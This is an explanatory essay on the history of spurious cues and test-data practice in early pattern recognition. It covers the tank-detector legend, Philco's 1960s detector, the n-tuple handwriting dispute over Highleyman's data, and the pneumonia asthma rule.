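Suppose a picture has N pixels. The two classes differ by d in mean brightness, and within each class the brightness of a pixel varies with standard deviation s. If the pixels vary independently, the chance variations largely cancel, and the average over the whole picture has a standard deviation of only s/√N. The best threshold lies halfway between the two classes, at a distance of d/2 from each. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation of the average gives d√N/2s, and so

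error rate = Φ(−d√N / 2s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x.

The Mark I had 400 sensors. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a July 1958 New York Times article that announced the same number of photo cells. For N = 400, √N is 20. If d is a tenth of s, the error rate is Φ(−1), or about 16%. If d is three tenths of s, the error rate is Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. A single pixel would be nearly useless in either case, with error rates of 48% and 44%.

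These differences are quite small for a machine whose pictures consist of 400 black or white dots. Suppose each dot in a dim picture has an even chance of being white. On average 200 will be white, with a standard deviation of 10. If a second class of pictures averages 220 white dots, a threshold of 210 gives the 16% error rate. If it averages 260, a threshold of 230 gives about 0.13%.

The perfect score in the standard story is plausible only with the larger difference. With that difference, the error rate is 0.13%, and the chance of classifying 100 held-back photographs without a mistake is about 87%. With the smaller difference, the error rate is 16%, and the chance falls to about 3 in 100 million.

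Training could well produce such weights. Suppose the sensors connect directly to the response unit and the tank pictures are brighter. Under the Mark I's rule, an error on a tank picture adds that picture to the weights, and an error on an empty scene subtracts that picture. After several errors of each kind, the trees and clearings of individual scenes partly cancel, while the difference in brightness builds up across all the weights. In the Mark I, the sensors connected to the response unit through association units. If more of a unit's wires counted towards switching it on than against, it would tend to come on for brighter pictures, so brightness would still have affected the weights indirectly.

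The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the pixels vary independently. Neighbouring pixels often show the same leaf or patch of ground, so they vary together. If they varied in identical blocks of four, 400 pixels would carry as much information as 100, and the error rate at d = 0.3s would rise from 0.13% to about 7%.

Variation that affects the whole picture does more damage. Some photographs are brighter all over than others of the same class, perhaps because of a longer exposure or a more open stretch of wood. If every pair of pixels has a correlation of ρ for this reason, the average brightness has a variance of

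(s²/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so N pixels are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the 400 pixels are worth about ten, and no number of extra pixels would take the total above ten. The table gives the resulting error rates.

| Difference in mean brightness | Independent pixels | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 16% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.3s | 0.13% | 9% | 32% |
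| 1s | practically 0 | below 0.001% | 6% |

How far this protects a classifier depends on how varied the photographs are. In a collection from many places, seasons and cameras, overall brightness varies widely within each class, which hides a small difference between the classes. But the researchers in the story photographed one wood on one or two days. If each class was photographed in the same light, with the same camera and roll of film, its pictures would have been about equally bright, and even a modest difference between the two days or the two rolls could have separated the classes.

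Adjusting every picture to the same average brightness would remove the brightness cue. It would not remove the shadows in the Dreyfus brothers' version, because sunlight also changes the contrast within a picture. Branwen points out that people who train modern networks often make such adjustments, and also brighten or darken the training pictures at random. In the calculation, these random changes raise ρ, so a network that relied on average brightness would make more mistakes during training, which would push it towards using other features.

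Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, retold the story and then tested a modern image classifier on a photograph of a tank. When they covered parts of the treads, the network's confidence that the image showed a tank fell by a large amount, and Branwen notes that covering the sky made little difference. However, they had not trained their network on two rolls of film, and its good performance on one picture doesn't show what a perceptron might have done in the early 1960s.

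## The Philco tank detector of 1962 to 1964

Philco's tank detector is the closest known match to the story among the real projects of the period, but people were slow to connect the two. When Kaufman looked for a source in 2015, one suggestion was a collection of images from Fort Carson, a US Army post, but it was dated November 1993, and the Dreyfus brothers had published their version in 1992. Kaufman had also assumed that nobody could have attempted such a detector more than five or ten years before their article. In October 2017 a commenter sent him a paper from 1964, and he withdrew the assumption.

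*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a statistical procedure for finding "complex targets" in aerial photographs. In his foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks and statistical pattern recognition, quoted at length in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Kanal says that the targets were tanks, that a US Army agency paid for the project, and that his group designed the network in 1962 and 1963. The wider purpose was to have a machine screen aerial film for places that deserved a closer look.

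### From photograph to decision

The detector first applied a Laplacian filter, which picked out places where the brightness changed abruptly, and then a threshold, which turned the result into black and white. Feature units then processed small overlapping patches of this black-and-white image. Two further levels of units combined the results from the patches to classify the picture as showing a tank or not.

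Kanal called the feature units "feature logics". Each was a threshold unit, like those in a perceptron, but received only one patch of the image. Kanal and Randall explain that at the next level, a set of classification functions made "sub-decisions" from these local features. A final level combined the sub-decisions. That makes three layers of threshold units, although Kanal says the group called it a two-layer network because it did not count the input as a layer.

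Kanal's group estimated the weights at each level of the network from statistics of the sample images, rather than training the network by correcting its errors, because a label gives the correct answer only for the last unit. If the network calls a tank a bush, the label does not show which feature units should have behaved differently. Rosenblatt and two colleagues had written about training networks with several layers, but Kanal found their paper "murky indeed" and saw no procedure in it that was sure to settle on an answer.

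Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936, shows how such an estimate can work, though Philco's own formulas may have differed. Let m₁ be the list of average feature values for the tank samples and m₀ the same list for the other samples. Let S be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how far the features vary together. The weights are

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

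A feature gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between the classes and it varies little within them. The matrix also corrects for features that repeat one another, which is useful when patches overlap. Suppose two feature units each come on for 60% of the tank samples and 20% of the others. If they vary independently within each class, each gets a weight of 2. If their correlation is 0.8, because they cover nearly the same area, each gets about 1.1. The PAPA machine's formula would have counted the shared evidence twice.

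None of this protects a classifier against a spurious cue. If a feature unit came on for most of the tank samples because their film was grainier, the difference in averages would be real, and the formula would give the unit a large weight.

### The choice of photographs

Whether such a cue was available depends on how Philco assembled its samples. Kanal and Randall designed their first-level functions from samples of the target class and of other images. Branwen describes the photographs as tiny and says that their number roughly fits the tank story. He also thinks that the aircraft flew too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and that the lighting was similar throughout and perhaps controlled. This is his reading of the paper, for which he gives no figures, and Philco did not test it.

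Similar lighting would be a strong defence if it held across both classes. One frame of aerial film can cover a tank and a good deal of empty ground, so tank and background samples can easily be cut from the same frames. They then share the same weather, exposure and development, and none of these can separate the classes. Any of them could if the background samples came from a different flight. Branwen does not say where Philco's background samples came from, so his conclusion that the group constructed its dataset correctly goes further than his evidence.

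Even with matched frames, a classifier might have detected tracks or roads instead of tanks, because tanks leave tracks in soft ground and tend to stand near roads. These cues would be spurious only if they did not accompany tanks where the Army meant to use the machine. For screening, fresh tracks might even be worth reporting.

### What the Laplacian removes

The best argument that the Philco detector did not depend on brightness is its Laplacian filter. The engineers state in their 1962 report on screening, which Branwen quotes, that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with gradual changes across the picture. They were also looking at ways to correct for the aircraft's altitude, which changes the size of a tank in the picture.

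On a grid of brightness values I(x, y), the simplest version of the Laplacian adds up a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the point itself:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4I(x, y)

Adding a constant c to the whole picture adds 4c through the neighbours and subtracts 4c through the centre, so L stays the same. A steady slope in brightness, such as a picture that gets evenly lighter from left to right, also cancels, because the neighbour on one side is brighter than the centre by exactly as much as the opposite neighbour is darker.

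A row of six points that crosses from dark ground to light ground might have the values 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 30. If the rows above and below are identical, the filter gives 0, 20, −20, 0 for the four middle points. Haze that added 50 to every point would leave these four numbers unchanged, so a classifier that received only the filtered picture could not have measured the haze.

The filter gives reason to doubt that the detector could have used overall brightness, because it came before the threshold that reduced the pictures to black and white. Branwen gives the reduction itself as another reason, but that step alone would not have ruled out the use of brightness. The Mark I also reduced its pictures to black and white, and a brighter scene switched on more of its sensors.

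He also wonders whether a question like Fredkin's led Philco to report results for black-and-white images, to rule out brightness as the explanation. Good results on filtered images would show that a classifier could work without overall brightness, but an earlier version that used unfiltered images could still have relied on it.

### Sunlight multiplies brightness

The cancellation works for a constant added to every point, but a change in sunlight does not add a constant. The light reaching the camera from a patch of ground is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects, so doubling the sunlight doubles every value. Multiplying an image by a constant multiplies its Laplacian by the same constant. When the sunlight doubles, the row in the example becomes 20, 20, 20, 60, 60, 60, and the filter now gives 0, 40, −40, 0.

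Whether this matters depends on the threshold applied next. If the machine marks every point with a filtered value above 30, it marks nothing in the first row and one point in the second, although the ground is the same. A threshold scaled to the average size of the filtered values in each picture would remove the difference. A threshold of zero would also remove it, because doubling a number does not change its sign, but the machine would then mark about half the points on flat ground because of the film's random grain. Branwen found the 1964 paper's description of this step hard to follow and does not say how Philco set its threshold.

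How well the Laplacian protected the detector against changes in sunlight depends partly on what the scanner measured. Over film's normal working range, the density of a developed negative (how dark it is) rises with the logarithm of the exposure, so doubling the light adds the same amount of density everywhere, and the Laplacian removes it. A scanner that measured density would therefore have given the detector good protection, but one that measured the light passing through the film would not, because the change in sunlight would still multiply every value. Longer development causes a separate problem, because it increases the contrast between light and dark areas and so multiplies the differences in density.

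A rough calculation shows how well a classifier could separate two classes of pictures using contrast alone. Suppose the filtered values in a picture follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the machine marks every point above a fixed threshold of 1.5σ. It will mark 6.7% of the points. If a second class of pictures has 20% more contrast, the same threshold is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the machine will mark 10.6%. In a picture of 400 points, the number the Mark I used, it will mark about 27 points in the first class and 42 in the second. If the points vary independently, a classifier that assigned pictures with 34 or more marks to the second class would misclassify about 8% of the pictures.

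The network could use a property of the whole picture even though each feature unit covered only a small patch, because the later levels combined the patches. If the 400 points were divided into 16 separate patches of 25, and each feature unit came on when its patch contained at least three marks, each unit would come on in 23% of the duller pictures and 50% of the others. A final unit that assigned a picture to the second class when at least six of the 16 were on would misclassify about 14% of the duller pictures and 10% of the others. This is slightly worse than counting marks over the whole picture but far better than chance.

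Real photographs would give higher error rates than these. A ploughed field has many more edges than a meadow, so the number of marks would vary widely among pictures taken in the same light. Like plain brightness, the cue would be useful only if the scenes within each class were fairly uniform.

### Shadows pass through the filter

The Laplacian preserves shadows better than brightness, because it picks out abrupt changes such as the edge of a shadow. Under a clear sky, trees and buildings cast sharp shadows, whose outlines will appear in the filtered picture. Under thick cloud, they cast hardly any. Adjusting overall brightness will not remove this difference, and a threshold that adapts to each picture will not remove it reliably.

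The processed picture also preserves the direction of a shadow. In the row of six points, the positive value falls on the dark side of the border, so a machine that marks only positive values puts its marks just inside each shadow. A tree's shadow falls to the west in the morning and to the east in the afternoon, and the marks change sides with it. A feature unit on a patch of the picture could learn to respond to one arrangement and not the other.

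Shadows are a useful cue for an aerial tank detector because tanks cast them. But if the tank samples came from a sunny day and the background samples from a cloudy one, any tree's shadow would also count as evidence for a tank.

The filter therefore rules out some versions of the tank story for Philco's machine and leaves others open.

| Supposed cue | Version | Could Philco's detector have used it? |
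|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sky | Fraser | Almost certainly not. Views from above contain no sky, and the filter leaves even areas blank |
| Overall brightness | Pereira; Fredkin's question | Not if the difference is a constant added to each point. Possibly if it multiplies the values and the threshold is fixed |
| Film development | Minsky | Not if one roll is evenly darker. Possibly if the rolls differ in contrast |
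| Shadows on a sunny day | Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Yes, if the two classes came from different weather |
| Angle of the shadows | Whitby | Yes, if the two classes came from different times of day |

The filter was least able to remove the cues described in the two versions with shadows, one of which is the earliest version in print. The case that Philco avoided the famous mistake therefore rests more on its choice of photographs than on its mathematics, and Branwen offers only an impression of that choice.

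### Classified reports and lost funding

Kanal took the Army's decision to classify the final reports as a sign of success. The project had been unclassified until then, and he says the Army classified it because the method worked "well enough in practice". But secrecy is weak evidence of accuracy, and he was writing about his own work nearly thirty years later. An army might classify a report on finding tanks from the air because of its subject, or because it revealed which targets the machine missed. Still, Kanal knew the project first-hand, and he would have had little reason to mention it in a foreword if he remembered it as an embarrassment.

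The group then lost its promised funding, which according to Kanal went to a team working on coherent optical filtering. This method searches a picture with laser light instead of electronic circuits. The light shines through a transparency of the photograph, and a lens spreads it into a pattern of the picture's spatial frequencies, with broad shapes near the centre and fine detail further out. A mask made from an image of the target lets through the light that matches, and a second lens forms an image with a bright spot wherever the target appears. The method searches the whole picture at once, which made it very attractive when computers were slow. Its main weakness is that a simple mask works only for a target of about the right size and orientation.

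Kanal blamed the decision on the "claimed promise" of the optical method and did not mention any failure of his own. In a 1968 article, he, Randall and their colleague T. J. Harley argued for their approach against both optical filtering and trainable machines. The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted the article. A group whose detector had publicly failed could still have written such an article, but would have found it harder to persuade readers.

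In his preface to the same collection, Agrawala says that the literature had no fully documented case histories outside the reading of printed characters, and that published accounts of commercial systems often left out crucial details. Given this, the lack of a full public account of Philco's detector is unremarkable, although Agrawala was not writing about military projects.

Kanal later studied how reliable such experiments were. In 1968 he and B. Chandrasekaran published a paper on how many samples a classifier needs. In the survey that opens Agrawala's collection, he reports that researchers since 1968 had worked out rules of thumb for the ratio of samples to features, and had studied how best to divide a fixed set of examples between design and testing. His group at Philco had worked without most of this guidance, which would have helped them avoid overfitting but not confounding.

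Branwen found no mention of a failure in the 1964 paper or in the foreword, but he also found no mention of a field deployment or further testing that could have exposed one. In most versions of the tank story, people discover the fault only when they try new photographs, so a spurious cue in a project without such a trial could have gone unnoticed. Kanal's phrase "in practice" may refer to a trial of this kind, or only to laboratory experiments. The classified reports might settle the matter, but nobody writing about the legend has cited them.

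Philco's was probably not the only tank detector. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a declassified document that the US Central Intelligence Agency released in 2005, covers experiments on "Tanks-Versus-Background" with an adaptive learning program. The 1962 Philco report also dealt with prenormalization, which means adjusting images to a common standard before a machine classifies them. The contractor may have been Philco, but the company's name has been removed from the released copy. If it was another firm, at least two groups tried to teach machines to find tanks, and a speaker from either could have given the talk that Fredkin heard.

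## Hand-printed characters and the first dispute over test data

Most of the surviving evidence about Philco's detector comes from the people who built it. Researchers working on machine reading of hand-printed characters in the same years left a better record, because they argued in a journal and exchanged their data. Two of them published a method in 1959, and two others reported in 1960 that they could not reproduce its results. One of the inventors then tested the method on his critics' characters and published a reply in 1961.

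### Random pairs and a memory table

In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) describe a method they developed at the Sandia Corporation in Albuquerque, later known as the n-tuple method because it uses the cells of an image in groups of n. An image fell on a grid of 10 by 15 photocells, and a computer recorded each cell as 1 if dark and 0 if light. The program divided the 150 cells at random into 75 pairs. Each pair could be in one of four states (00, 01, 10 or 11), and for every state of every pair the memory held a row of 36 bits, one for each character the system could learn.

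To learn from an example of the letter I, the program looked up the 75 rows that matched the current states of the pairs and set the bit for I in each row to 1. To read an unknown character, it looked up 75 rows in the same way, counted how many had the bit set for each of the 36 characters, and chose the character with the highest count. A character's count was therefore the number of pairs whose current state had already occurred with that character during training.

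A grid of six cells can illustrate the method. Cells 1 and 2 are in the top row, 3 and 4 in the middle, and 5 and 6 at the bottom. In this example, the random pairing joins 1 with 3, 2 with 4, and 5 with 6. The system learns two examples of an upright stroke, one down each column, and three examples of a dash, one along each row. It then has to read an upright stroke in the left column with a blot in the top right corner, so cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 are dark.

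| Pair | States learned for the stroke | States learned for the dash | State in the new image | Point to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 11, 00 | 10, 01, 00 | 11 | Stroke |
| 2 and 4 | 00, 11 | 10, 01, 00 | 10 | Dash |
| 5 and 6 | 10, 01 | 00, 11 | 10 | Stroke |

The system chooses the stroke by two points to one, although this image was not in its training data. This works because some combinations of dark and light cells never occur in a given shape. Bledsoe and Browning call these "forbidden states". In a clean upright stroke, for example, cells 1 and 3 always match. Single cells have no forbidden states here, because every cell is dark in some strokes and light in others, and the same is true of dashes. A table of single cells would therefore give both classes six points out of six for any image.

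Bledsoe and Browning saw the same effect with block print. When the system learned five alphabets separately, it read an average of 56% of the characters using single cells and 54% using pairs. When it learned all five together, the share fell to 46% with single cells and rose to 68% with pairs.

Larger groups rule out more states but need more memory. With N cells in separate groups of n and C characters to learn, the table needs

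2ⁿ × (N/n) × C

bits, which is 10,800 for pairs. A single group of all 150 cells would need 36 × 2¹⁵⁰ bits and, like the machine in Rosenblatt's proof, could read only images it had learned already. Small groups have the opposite weakness. As the system learns more varied examples, the table fills up with 1s, and every character starts to score well on every image.

### What the 1959 figures measured

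Bledsoe and Browning do not say whose writing they used or how many people supplied it. They count their training material in alphabets, each with one example of all 36 characters, and report results for at most 11 alphabets. Without further processing, the system read between 28% and 85% of the block print, depending on the alphabets and the grouping. It read roughly 25% to 50% of the handwritten script characters, doing best after learning 11 alphabets.

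The much higher figures in the paper, up to 100% for print and 94% for script, depended on word context. The program had a list of 677 common short words. It added up the letter scores for each word of the right length and chose the word with the highest total. In one test sentence, the system read "the" letter by letter as "tku" when it used pairs. Context corrected most of the sentence, but changed "is" to "it" and "usual" to "great". Bledsoe and Browning acknowledge that a larger vocabulary would have lowered the success rate. The figures with context depend on the word list as much as on character recognition, so nobody could expect them to hold for isolated letters.

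The test characters seem to have been separate from the training characters. Bledsoe and Browning write of identifying an "unlearned" character, and the poor results for script support this. A character the system had already learned would get the maximum score, so the system could misread it only if another character tied with it. With groups of five cells and a few alphabets, such ties would have been too rare to explain why the system misread most of the script.

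The tests were small, however. The percentages for script fit totals of about 70 to 110 characters. For example, 26.14% is 23 out of 88, and 58.56% is 65 out of 111. On a test of that size, chance gives a standard error of about five percentage points. Bledsoe and Browning also tried a dozen combinations of settings on script. If all twelve had a true success rate of 35% and independent errors, the best would have come out about seven points too high. That is too little to account for the larger gains, such as the rise from 25% to 53% in one result after every character was moved to the same corner of the grid.

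A more serious doubt is that the same few people may have written both the training and test alphabets. If so, the results show that the system could learn those people's writing, but they are weak evidence of how well it would read a stranger's.

### Fifty writers on punched cards

Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, needed a machine that could read strangers' writing. Highleyman (2017) recalls in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* that operators recorded long-distance calls on handwritten tickets, which clerks then copied on to punched cards for billing. Bell Labs wanted to automate the copying. Highleyman's scanner turned each character into a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells, because a punched card has twelve rows.

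Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits the scanner to Highleyman and his colleague Louis Kamentsky, who used it in 1959 to record 1,800 characters. Fifty people each wrote the 26 capital letters and ten digits once. Highleyman remembers Kamentsky joining only for a later attempt with another scanner, though he was writing more than half a century afterwards.

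For his thesis, Highleyman built a classifier for the digits alone. It drew a flat boundary between each pair of digits, 45 in all, and adjusted each one to reduce mistakes. He used half the samples to set the boundaries and the other half to test them. The classifier read 73% of the test digits correctly, and Bell Labs ended the project because that was not good enough for telephone bills.

### The exchange of 1960 and 1961

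Highleyman and Kamentsky also tried the n-tuple method on their characters. In June 1960 they published a comment reporting that they could not reproduce Bledsoe and Browning's results. Their success rates were so much lower than Bledsoe expected that he asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punched cards.

Bledsoe trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first time anyone divided data into training and test sets. Even after Bledsoe tuned the method's settings, it got about 60% of the characters wrong, so the critics were right that it did badly on these data. Bledsoe replied that the collection was too small and that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets.

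That defence was reasonable for large groups of cells, because a group of n cells has 2ⁿ possible states and 40 writers supply only 40 examples of each character. The table shows how many examples each state would have if all states were equally common.

| Cells in a group | Possible states | Examples per state, 40 writers | Examples per state, 1,000 writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 500 |
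| 2 | 4 | 10 | 250 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.25 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.16 | 3.9 |

Some states are much more common than others, so the shortage is less severe than these averages suggest. But with groups of eight, a new writer's A will often produce states that none of the 40 training writers produced, and the system will count them against A. Later work supported Bledsoe on this point. 37steps' *The peaking paradox*, a web article about pattern recognition, reports that Ullmann found in 1969 that adding n-tuples eventually made character recognition worse, and that more training samples helped.

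Leonard Uhr of the University of Michigan objected to the critics' reasoning on other grounds. In *A Possibly Misleading Conclusion as to the Inferiority of One Method* (1961), he argued that a method had come out worse than a rival that it was bound to outperform. The rival scored each cell separately by its probability of being dark. Highleyman was working on a method of that kind himself. His *An Analog Method for Character Recognition* (1961) matches an unknown character against an average character for each class, which consists of the probability of a mark at each point. He replied to Uhr in the same issue, in *Further Comments on the N-tuple Pattern Recognition Method* (1961).

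A simple argument supports Uhr's guarantee. Suppose a single-cell method gives each cell one weight for being dark and another for being light. A table for pairs can store the sum of the two cells' weights for each of the four states, and it will then give every image the same score as the single-cell method. It can also store values that no such sum could produce. The argument requires a table of graded numbers, whereas the 1959 tables stored only bits. It also shows only what a table could contain, and a table filled from 40 examples may be much worse than the best possible one. Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, later conceded that the n-tuple method had not yet demonstrated the power it appeared to have.

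In *Improved Memory Matrices for the n-Tuple Pattern Recognition Method*, Bledsoe and Bisson (1962) made the method more effective by changing how it learned, and described how to improve it further by choosing the groups of cells carefully. The original version had therefore been weaker than it needed to be, regardless of sample size.

### A shared test

Highleyman also sent the cards to Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation, who applied statistical decision theory to them. Chow kept Bledsoe's division of the writers and got an error rate of 41.7%. Both methods were trained on characters from the same 40 people and tested on characters from the same ten, so the two results were comparable in a way that the results of 1959 and 1960 had not been.

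Highleyman made at least six more copies, then publicly offered the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. Hardt and Recht traced at least another six copies to laboratories that included Honeywell, Imperial College in London and the Stanford Research Institute, and estimate there may have been fewer than twenty in all. They call the collection the first machine learning benchmark, meaning a shared dataset on which different groups can compare their methods.

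In *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), Highleyman separated the design of a recognition machine from its testing and studied how to divide a fixed number of samples between the two. By 1963 he had left pattern recognition.

The most thorough work on Highleyman's characters came from the Stanford Research Institute. In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) wanted to explain why general statistical methods had made errors on 42% to 60% of the characters. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an unknown character the label of the training character it most resembles. It was wrong on 47.5% of the test characters, whose closest matches were different letters or digits.

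Munson and colleagues then switched from comparing raw cells to measuring edges with 84 detectors. Each detector combined the evidence for edges of one orientation across a region of the image, so a stroke could shift a little without changing the result much. They trained the classifier with Carl Kesler's multi-class version of Rosenblatt's error correction. The error rate fell to 31.7%, and to 12% on the digits alone.

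| Reader | Error rate on letters and digits |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's n-tuple method | about 60% |
| Munson and colleagues, nearest neighbour | 47.5% |
| Chow's statistical method | 41.7% |
| Munson and colleagues, edge detectors | 31.7% |
| People, in informal tests | 15.7% |

The test set had 360 characters, 36 from each of ten writers, and the three machine results with decimals correspond to 171, 150 and 114 errors. If the characters were independent, Chow's figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. They are not quite independent, because one person's untidy handwriting can make many characters hard to recognize. A correlation of only 0.05 between characters by the same writer would widen the margin to about eight points. The comparisons between methods are more reliable, since every method was tested on the same ten writers.

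People have seen far more than 40 alphabets, yet they misread almost a sixth of these characters, so part of the difficulty lay in the images. Some pairs of characters are nearly impossible to tell apart in isolation. Readers who could only guess between O and zero, and between I and one, would get half of those four characters wrong, which alone gives an error rate of 5.6%. The coarse grid also made the characters harder to read, and Munson and colleagues recommended at least 20 by 20 cells. They proposed human performance as the standard for machines to meet.

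They also wanted hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character, where Highleyman had 50. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Hardt and Recht note that the training and test characters in its source data came from two different populations. The two groups were mixed and then divided again to make MNIST. This made comparisons between learning methods fairer, but it also turned something close to an external test into a held-out one.

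### A small sample, and no proven spurious cue

The dispute superficially resembles the tank story, since a method worked for its inventors and then failed on somebody else's images. A spurious cue is only one possible reason for such a failure. The comparison between the Albuquerque and Bell Labs collections was confounded, because the writers, the scanner and the shape of the grid were all different, and at Bell Labs there was no word context to help.

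The drop in accuracy was still real. Highleyman's characters were hand-printed, so they should be compared with the 1959 block print, not the script. The system had read 78% of the block print correctly after learning three alphabets in groups of three cells, but it read only about 40% of Highleyman's characters after learning 40 alphabets. The most likely explanation is that the earlier alphabets came from a few people, or were unusually neat, and that Highleyman's fifty writers varied much more. Training the system on one person's writing and testing it on another's would have settled the question.

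Bledsoe was right that the sample was small, but its size does not fully explain the errors of his n-tuple method, because better features roughly halved the error rate on the same data. The method compared cells in fixed positions, and different people do not put their strokes in the same places. Highleyman and Kamentsky also had some success with better features when they described digits by their closed loops, cusps and lines. A six, for example, was a loop at the bottom with a cusp above it.

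Neither side appears to have tested on its training characters, but Bledsoe may have introduced a milder form of the same fault when he tuned his settings. If he chose the settings that worked best on the ten test writers, the 60% error rate is too low, and later groups who reused those writers ran a similar risk. Duda and Hart, two of the three Stanford researchers, warned against this in their 1973 textbook, in a passage that Hardt and Recht quote. They called it "training on the testing data" and noted that it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new samples.

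Nobody in the exchange identified a spurious cue, and the most obvious kind is unlikely because each of the fifty people wrote every character once. A thick pen or slanting handwriting therefore appears equally often under all 36 labels and cannot help predict any of them. The same is true of the 1959 experiments if each alphabet was one person's work.

Balancing the writers does not rule out every artefact. For example, if everybody filled in the characters in the same order, the last ones might have been more hurried, or the scanner might have drifted while Highleyman worked through them. A classifier given only the amount of ink in each character, or its position on the grid, would show how much such differences could contribute. That test requires the 1,800 characters, and in a 2021 thread that Gwern Branwen reposted, Recht asked whether anyone knew where to find a copy.

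## Pneumonia predictions that depended on treatment and hospital

In the mid-1990s, a group centred on the University of Pittsburgh trained classifiers on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The group wanted to help doctors admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Each record had 46 variables, such as age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

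For decisions about home treatment, the most important error is predicting survival for a patient who dies. Among the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of one another whether this low-risk group contained 10% of the patients or 60%. Cooper and colleagues calculated that at least 27,000 test cases would be needed to show a reliable difference between any of the other models and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum into a probability.

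### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods learned rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes its use on the same patients. One program generated many if–then rules, such as one that predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. A second program chose among the rules, counting it as a much worse error to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk".

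*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The way such a system rates its rules shows how this could happen. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, give a formula from a later version:

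strength = (correct predictions + 1) / (patients covered by the rule + 2)

Suppose 200 patients have asthma and 190 of them survive. The rule "if asthma, then low risk" has a strength of 191/202, or about 0.95. A rule that predicted survival for everybody would score about 0.89. Asthma therefore appears to lower risk, but the formula doesn't account for why the patients survived.

Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of patients overall. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner.

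The association is well supported. Caruana and colleagues found it again in the 14,199 records with a newer model that also took account of age and the other variables, so it is unlikely that the patients with asthma were simply younger. The explanation is less certain, because they give no figures for the treatment these patients received. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild. Because the database contained only inpatients, the asthma group would then have included a disproportionate number of mild cases. In each of these explanations, the low death rate comes from what doctors and patients did about asthma, not from asthma itself.

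The asthma rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 papers. The 2005 study used a second database, and its final 35 rules do not seem to mention asthma. The story of the rule's discovery therefore rests on an account published twenty years after the first paper. But Rich Caruana worked on the original project and the data survived, so his team could check the pattern, which nobody has been able to do with the tank photographs.

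### Why a correct prediction can mislead doctors

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to compare two risks. Write R for the patient's risk of death in hospital, with the care that hospitals usually give such patients, and H for the risk at home. Then

benefit of admission = H − R

Researchers could use the records to estimate R but not H, because every patient in them had been admitted. The invented figures below show why a low R does not justify sending a patient home.

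| Patient | R, risk in hospital | H, risk at home | Deaths prevented by admitting 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| Without asthma | 10% | 12% | 2 |

A model that estimates R perfectly will rank the patients with asthma as safer. If a hospital has room for only half of the patients and admits those with the higher predicted risk, it will send home the people who would have gained most from admission.

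Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed that inpatients with a very low probability of death would also have a very low probability of death at home. They noted that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but that this would be unethical. The assumption probably fails for patients with asthma.

Adding outpatients to the data helps, but does not remove the problem. The 2005 study had 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home, and predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. The best model, a neural network, classed 394 of the 686 test patients as suitable for home treatment, and five of these (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 of the test patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. These figures suggest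 that the network could have kept more people out of hospital without harming them, but they rely on the assumption that the 132 of its 394 patients who had been treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. Some of those 132 may have done well only because of hospital care.

Some evidence suggests that predictions of this kind can be used safely. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The doctors presumably still made the decisions, and would have been unlikely to send a patient with severe asthma home because the model predicted a low risk of death.

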